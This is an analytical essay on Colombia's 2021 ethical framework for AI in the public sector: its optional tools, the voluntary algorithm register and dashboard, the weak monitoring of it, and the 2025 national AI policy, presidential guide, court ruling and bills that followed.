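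The final text probably does not keep the confusion matrix and F1 as requirements. In the draft, they belong to the tool on reliable system design, which Muñoz and colleagues describe as a recommendation. They list the tool's technical goals as trustworthiness, security and solidity, as does a summary of Guío Español's final text that Bogotá's health department circulated in 2023. Both summaries omit accuracy, which came first in the draft, and neither mentions the confusion matrix or F1. Both are short, so these omissions do not prove that the requirement was dropped. ICBF, which had the final text when it wrote, used a confusion matrix but did not include F1 among its measures.

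### The risk matrix

For risk management, the draft borrows a matrix from Singapore's 2020 model framework for AI governance. An organisation uses it to rate how likely a decision is to harm the person concerned and how severe that harm would be. The ratings depend on the setting, since a wrong medical diagnosis does far more damage than a wrong product recommendation.

In the invented case, the system wrongly flags 40 of 900 honest claimants, or 4.4%, which an official might call a low probability. The severity is also low if a flag only leads a colleague to reread the file, but high if it stops the payment at once. The matrix is useful here because the agency can change the severity rating without modifying the software.

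Guío Español added several practices to go with it. Organisations should look for bias in their training data, on the assumption that almost no database is free of it, and keep managers informed of how the system performs. They should also pass on knowledge when key staff leave, which is important in any government where advisers change with the minister.

The matrix's weakness is that no rating has a fixed consequence. The draft mentions a German proposal with five levels of regulation, from none for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous, but attaches nothing similar to its own matrix. Singapore's model also lets organisations decide how much human involvement a decision needs. Colombian agencies do not have that choice in the first stage under the framework's principle of human control, so the matrix can only help them decide how closely a person should check a decision.

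### Freedom to choose

Guío Español acknowledged that none of the tools guarantees success, because governments everywhere were still experimenting. Other tools could be added to his list, and a body could use only those that suited its needs. He also let each body choose its methods and the officials responsible.

There is a decent case for not requiring every agency to use all the tools. Agrosavia, the agricultural research corporation, uses AI to analyse farmers' soil data and sends back advice on fertiliser, as Muñoz and colleagues describe. The child-welfare institute holds records on vulnerable children. A privacy impact assessment is essential for the institute but only modestly useful for Agrosavia, and requiring all the tools from both would waste Agrosavia's time. Agencies forced to complete a long list may also treat it as paperwork.

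ICBF's guide is the best evidence that flexibility can work. The institute turned general ideas into instructions for its own analysts, with pilots and an ethical review before and after launch, preferably by someone independent. It required every project to check for discrimination by migration status and socioeconomic level, neither of which is on the draft's list of characteristics. But it left disability, religion and sexual orientation off the compulsory check, though the draft names all three. The framework may not have contributed much to the guide, since the guide's other two references are manuals from the Inter-American Development Bank, and several of its definitions come from one of them.

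The objection is that agencies don't have to use any particular tool. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* quotes the final text's description of itself as a "non-mandatory guide". An agency could write a code of conduct, which takes little effort, skip the legitimacy test, which might stop a project, and still say it had applied the framework's tools. Agencies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to select tools in this way.

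The objection seems stronger than the case for full freedom, because there were options between the two extremes. The draft left most tools optional but made two measures compulsory. The government could have kept that approach and improved it, for example by requiring the legitimacy test and error rates for each group whenever a system affects someone's rights or income. Agrosavia's fertiliser advice would probably have been exempt from both requirements.

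Leaving the responsible officials unnamed is harder to defend, since even a small agency can put one person in charge. The draft's governance tool asked organisations to assign clear roles for managing risk, monitoring models and training staff. Muñoz and colleagues omit this tool and four others from their account, where they suggest that a single ethicist on a presidential task force could do several of these jobs.

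## How was its use monitored, and what has followed it?

The framework lets agencies choose their own tools and assess their own systems, so the government needed a way to see whether they were doing so. It chose a website. Muñoz and colleagues call it the Ethical Algorithm Register, a platform where public bodies report their AI projects. Each entry covers:

- what the project does and how it uses AI
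- its ethical risks and what the body is doing to reduce them
- how the body prevents discrimination
- whom to contact about it

Members of the public can use the platform to send in questions, concerns or examples of good practice.

The list is a reasonable start, but it omits error rates, the origin of the training data and the names of any suppliers. Someone refused a benefit could learn that the agency had considered discrimination, but not how often its software was wrong.

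It is also unclear whether agencies had to take part. Muñoz and colleagues write in one passage that all public bodies using AI "must report" their algorithms, and in another that the framework "encourages" bodies to use the register. The second description fits better with a guide that carries no penalties. If the register is voluntary, nobody can tell from it how much AI the state uses, because an agency with no entry may have no AI or may not have reported it.

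Colombia wanted a national register modelled on the city registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki had each created in 2020. A national register is harder to compile because the entries must come from ministries, institutes and public corporations rather than the departments of one local government, and somebody needs the authority and staff to collect them.

### One platform or two?

Other sources refer to a "dashboard" instead of a register. *Colombia*, a page by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) programme fAIr LAC about its Colombian hub, describes a government dashboard for monitoring how public bodies apply the framework. The OECD's *Dashboard para la implementación de los Principios Éticos de IA*, an entry in its database of AI policies, gives the platform's Spanish name.

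The register and the dashboard are probably the same platform. They have the same purpose and users, and Muñoz and colleagues cite something called "Govcodashboard" as their source for the child-welfare institute's adoption project. However, just after describing that project and others like it, they write that the register is an opportunity to deepen the evaluation of ethical principles in them. This suggests that the adoption project was on the dashboard but not on the register, unless its register entry contained very little detail.

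### Publicity instead of sanctions

Muñoz and colleagues expected the platform to change behaviour without any penalties. They argue that because the information is public, agencies have a reputation to protect and will compete to apply the principles well. Contact details let citizens question the people running a project, who then have to justify their work. They also count this public scrutiny as a form of human oversight of AI.

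Some of this is plausible. An official who has to write down a system's risks may notice one that nobody had considered, even if no citizen reads the entry. But the competition only works between agencies that report. An agency with a bad system can protect its reputation more easily by staying off the site, because nobody will notice the omission without a complete list of government systems.

The agencies that do report also write their own entries. An agency that honestly lists five risks may look worse than one that lists a single risk, and a journalist would struggle to tell which had the safer system. Citizens can complain, but their complaints go to the body that runs the project. Muñoz and colleagues do not describe anyone who would check the entries or make an agency reply.

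### The hub and the ethicist

fAIr LAC helped the government with the dashboard, and lists support for its design, development and implementation among the Colombian hub's main lines of work. The hub also set out to help public bodies apply the framework, reduce ethical risks in their AI projects, and promote responsible AI among private firms, especially start-ups. It also supported a mission of Colombian and foreign experts on talent, employment and sustainability.

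fAIr LAC names one project applying the framework, with the Department of Social Prosperity, which runs cash transfer programmes. The system looks for anomalies when officials verify applicants' documents. Projects like this most need outside scrutiny, since a false alarm could delay money for a poor family. fAIr LAC describes the work as analysing projects and establishing measures for responsible use, but its summary doesn't include the measures or any results. The project is evidence that at least one agency received help with the framework, but not that applicants were better protected.

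Inside government, the main safeguard was to be an ethicist on an AI task force in the president's office. The ethicist would make sure that projects involving the office used AI ethically. Muñoz and colleagues suggest the ethicist could also assess risks, determine how much human involvement a decision needed, manage the training and selection of models, monitor them after launch and review the channels for public feedback.

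The ethicist's job is far too much for one person if more than a handful of agencies are using AI. It also combines helping to select models with judging them later, and someone who helped select a model is poorly placed to judge it. The paper compares this arrangement with Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, which has several advisers. It lists the hiring of the ethicist among the tools Colombia had already used, but says the country "is launching" the task force, so it is hard to know how much of this arrangement ever operated.

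### How much did agencies use it?

There is very little evidence of how the framework was used or what effect it had. Muñoz and colleagues cite only one dashboard entry, the adoption project. They write as if every public-sector AI project were on the platform, but give no count of projects or agencies. fAIr LAC and the OECD also describe the dashboard without giving a count. It isn't clear when agencies stopped filing entries, or whether the site stayed online after the Duque government ended. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the framework's effects.

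On 14 February 2025, under President Gustavo Petro, CONPES approved document 4144, a new national AI policy titled *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). In it, the council wrote that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of the framework's mechanisms. The dashboard was meant to do all three, but the council did not mention it in its review of AI ethics policy, even to explain why it had failed.

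The dashboard may have closed by then, or the new team may have known about it but thought it too weak to count. Either way, the government could not say how far its agencies were applying the principles more than three years after the framework was finalized.

UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025) assesses how ready the country is to apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It reports that, according to the government's tracking system, agencies had carried out 98.75% of CONPES 3975, the policy that ordered the framework. This figure doesn't show whether agencies used the framework, because the system measures progress on planned actions. One of those actions was writing a framework, which the government could complete without any agency using it.

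Meanwhile, public bodies have kept adopting AI. The OECD database includes RADAR, which looks for unusual patterns in health claims and payments at ADRES, the agency that manages public health funds, and ranks cases for people to review. It also includes a tool that helps officials in Cali answer questions about municipal services. UNESCO describes a programme to bring AI models into 50 local and regional administrations. These scattered examples don't show what share of the state's systems the dashboard ever covered, but they do show that a register would have plenty to record.

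### The argument for binding rules

In *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, Colombian legal scholars had already cited the framework's lack of force in arguing for a code with sanctions. UNESCO takes a similar view of voluntary rules but recommends a more gradual remedy. In the foreword to its assessment, Lidia Brito, a senior UNESCO official, writes that the light regulation that has been the norm so far is insufficient. The assessment finds that Colombia's AI policy documents are not binding, that no public authority is in charge of AI, and that poor coordination has fragmented policy.

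UNESCO's recommendations include updating the 2012 data protection law, writing guidelines for classifying and supervising AI risks in each sector, and creating indicators of ethical adoption. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where organisations can test new systems under supervision. The Presidency helped produce the assessment, and several ministries commented on it.

UNESCO's account of the framework's origins is less reliable. It describes the framework as an attempt to adopt the ethical principles of the OECD and UNESCO, but UNESCO's members approved their recommendation in November 2021, a month after the framework's final version. At most, the framework could have drawn on drafts of that recommendation.

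A common objection to early regulation is that it would deter useful projects, and Muñoz and colleagues argue for soft law partly on this basis. The concern is fair for a small agency without specialist lawyers, which might drop a harmless project to avoid the paperwork. But they also report that organisations may avoid AI because they have no mechanism for dealing with bias, privacy and accountability. A clear rule could make projects easier for those organisations to approve. The paper has no Colombian figures to show which effect is larger.

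They do offer a compromise, based on an experiment in Finland by Open Loop, a programme that tests draft policies with companies. Lawmakers would prescribe a procedure for assessing risk instead of fixing in advance which uses are dangerous, and organisations would have to document and justify how they had reduced the risks.

Data protection is a useful test of what binding rules achieve, because Colombia has had a law on it since 2012 and a regulator that can punish violations. UNESCO cites the regulator's 2021 study of security measures in companies and public bodies, which found that compliance had improved by 15.68% since 2019 but non-compliance was still 59.41% on some fundamental points, such as auditing information systems. Sanctions alone didn't ensure compliance, but the regulator could measure the failure and see it shrinking, which nobody could do for the framework.

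This suggests starting with a binding duty to report. Filling in an entry takes an agency little effort, so the duty would deter few projects, and the entries would provide the evidence needed to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

### What the 2025 AI policy does

CONPES credits the framework with giving the public sector specific recommendations and mechanisms for applying them. It also notes that Decree 1263 of 2022, on public digital transformation, repeated some of them. This may be the closest the framework has come to legal force, although only the parts repeated in the decree are covered.

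The council criticized the lack of tools for checking compliance and pointed out that the framework came before the rapid growth of AI, especially generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The second gap is real because the accuracy measures in the 2020 draft suit a program that labels a claim as fraudulent or honest, but are much less useful for a chatbot that gives a citizen a fluent but wrong answer about a deadline.

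In response, the policy has a line of action to develop ways of verifying and evaluating how the public and private sectors apply ethical principles. This is probably more urgent than rewriting the principles. It also brings companies back into scope, after the framework had narrowed to public bodies. The whole policy has 106 actions running to 2030 and a budget of about 479 billion pesos, nearly four times that of CONPES 3975.

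According to the council, an informal working group of the Presidency, the planning department and three ministries had coordinated AI policy since 2023, but no formal structure existed. The council wanted bodies with clear powers to promote ethical AI and check that agencies complied. Its account of these arrangements does not mention the ethicist in the president's office.

### A new guide from the Presidency

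The Presidency's *Uso responsable de la IA*, which its digital transformation team wrote no earlier than July 2025, covers much of the same ground for national public bodies. Its six principles are:

1. Human centrality and the public good
2. Transparency, explainability and accountability
3. Equity, equality and non-discrimination
4. Privacy, data governance and security
5. Robustness, reliability and security
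6. Environmental sustainability and social well-being

The Presidencia de la República presents these principles as minimums and urges each body to add its own. The principle on the environment is new. Children no longer have their own principle, though the privacy principle gives them special attention. The principle of human control is also more flexible than in the 2020 draft. The guide rules out leaving critical decisions exclusively to AI, and it describes chatbots as useful for handling large numbers of routine queries.

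The newer document does not formally replace the 2021 framework or cite it in the main text or bibliography, although the same office published both. The nearest thing to a citation is a footnote that describes UNESCO's assessment as being for implementing "the ethical framework" for AI in the country, without giving the framework's title or date. An official with both documents would have no instructions on which to follow, but the newer one is the obvious choice.

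It also improves on several of the framework's weak points. It calls for regular audits that include a system's wider social effects, clear ways to appeal against decisions made with AI, and compulsory impact assessments before high-risk systems are launched.

The guide's worked example, a system for prioritising surgery, is based on one in England's Cheshire and Merseyside region. It includes numerical tests of fairness. One divides the rate of favourable results in one socioeconomic group by the rate in another, and the ratio should be between 0.80 and 1.25. If 30% of poorer patients and 40% of richer ones received an early operation, the ratio would be 0.75 and the hospital would have to adjust the model.

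The example also shows that a formula can have effects that aren't obvious from its weights. Clinical urgency makes up about 40% of a patient's priority score and fairness of access about 30%. If each is scored out of 100, a patient with the greatest barriers to care gains 30 points over someone with none. Because each point of urgency adds only 0.4 to the total, that patient would rank ahead of someone up to 75 points more urgent, all else being equal. The team warns that the weights are illustrative and that local clinicians must set their own. But a hospital could still pass the fairness test while operating on patients in an order that most doctors would reject.

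The guide is inconsistent about the register of national agencies' AI systems. One table advises the government to keep the register up to date, as if it existed, but the recommendations at the end call for establishing one. They also insist that it be obligatory, which in effect abandons the idea that voluntary disclosure would work. Because the guide is not binding, the team could only recommend this obligation. The guide describes itself as an indispensable step towards binding legal rules.

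### The court and Congress

The case for a compulsory register rests partly on the Constitutional Court's ruling T-067 of 2025. According to the Presidencia de la República, the ruling defines the aim of algorithmic transparency as letting the public understand how automated systems process data and make decisions that affect their lives. The inspector general's office and the ombudsman followed the ruling with Directive 007 of 2025. In the Presidency's reading, transparency guidelines must now include a systematic assessment of whether to publish all or part of the source code of high-risk systems.

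This gives citizens a stronger position than the dashboard did. Under the framework, they could write to a contact address, with no guarantee of an answer. Access to public information is a constitutional right, and UNESCO notes that people can defend it through a *tutela*, a court action to protect fundamental rights. The law still has exceptions, including for trade secrets, so a supplier can object to disclosure much as it could under the 2020 draft. But an agency that refuses a request may have to justify its decision to a judge.

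Congress has moved more slowly. When UNESCO wrote its assessment, the country's only AI law was Law 2502 of 2025, which increases the penalty for impersonating someone if the offender uses AI. On 28 July 2025, the science ministry, with the ICT and education ministries, introduced Senate bill 043, a much broader bill meant to combine the competing proposals in Congress. The OECD describes a July 2025 bill, evidently the same one, that would apply to everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle and sort systems into four levels of risk. Such a classification could attach fixed duties to each level, which the framework's risk matrix did not do.

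Guío Español had expected ethics to come first and regulation to follow once evidence had built up. Bills have since been introduced, but the dashboard seems to have supplied little of that evidence. The 2025 bill does not appear to have settled the question of regulation, since another bill followed in July 2026.
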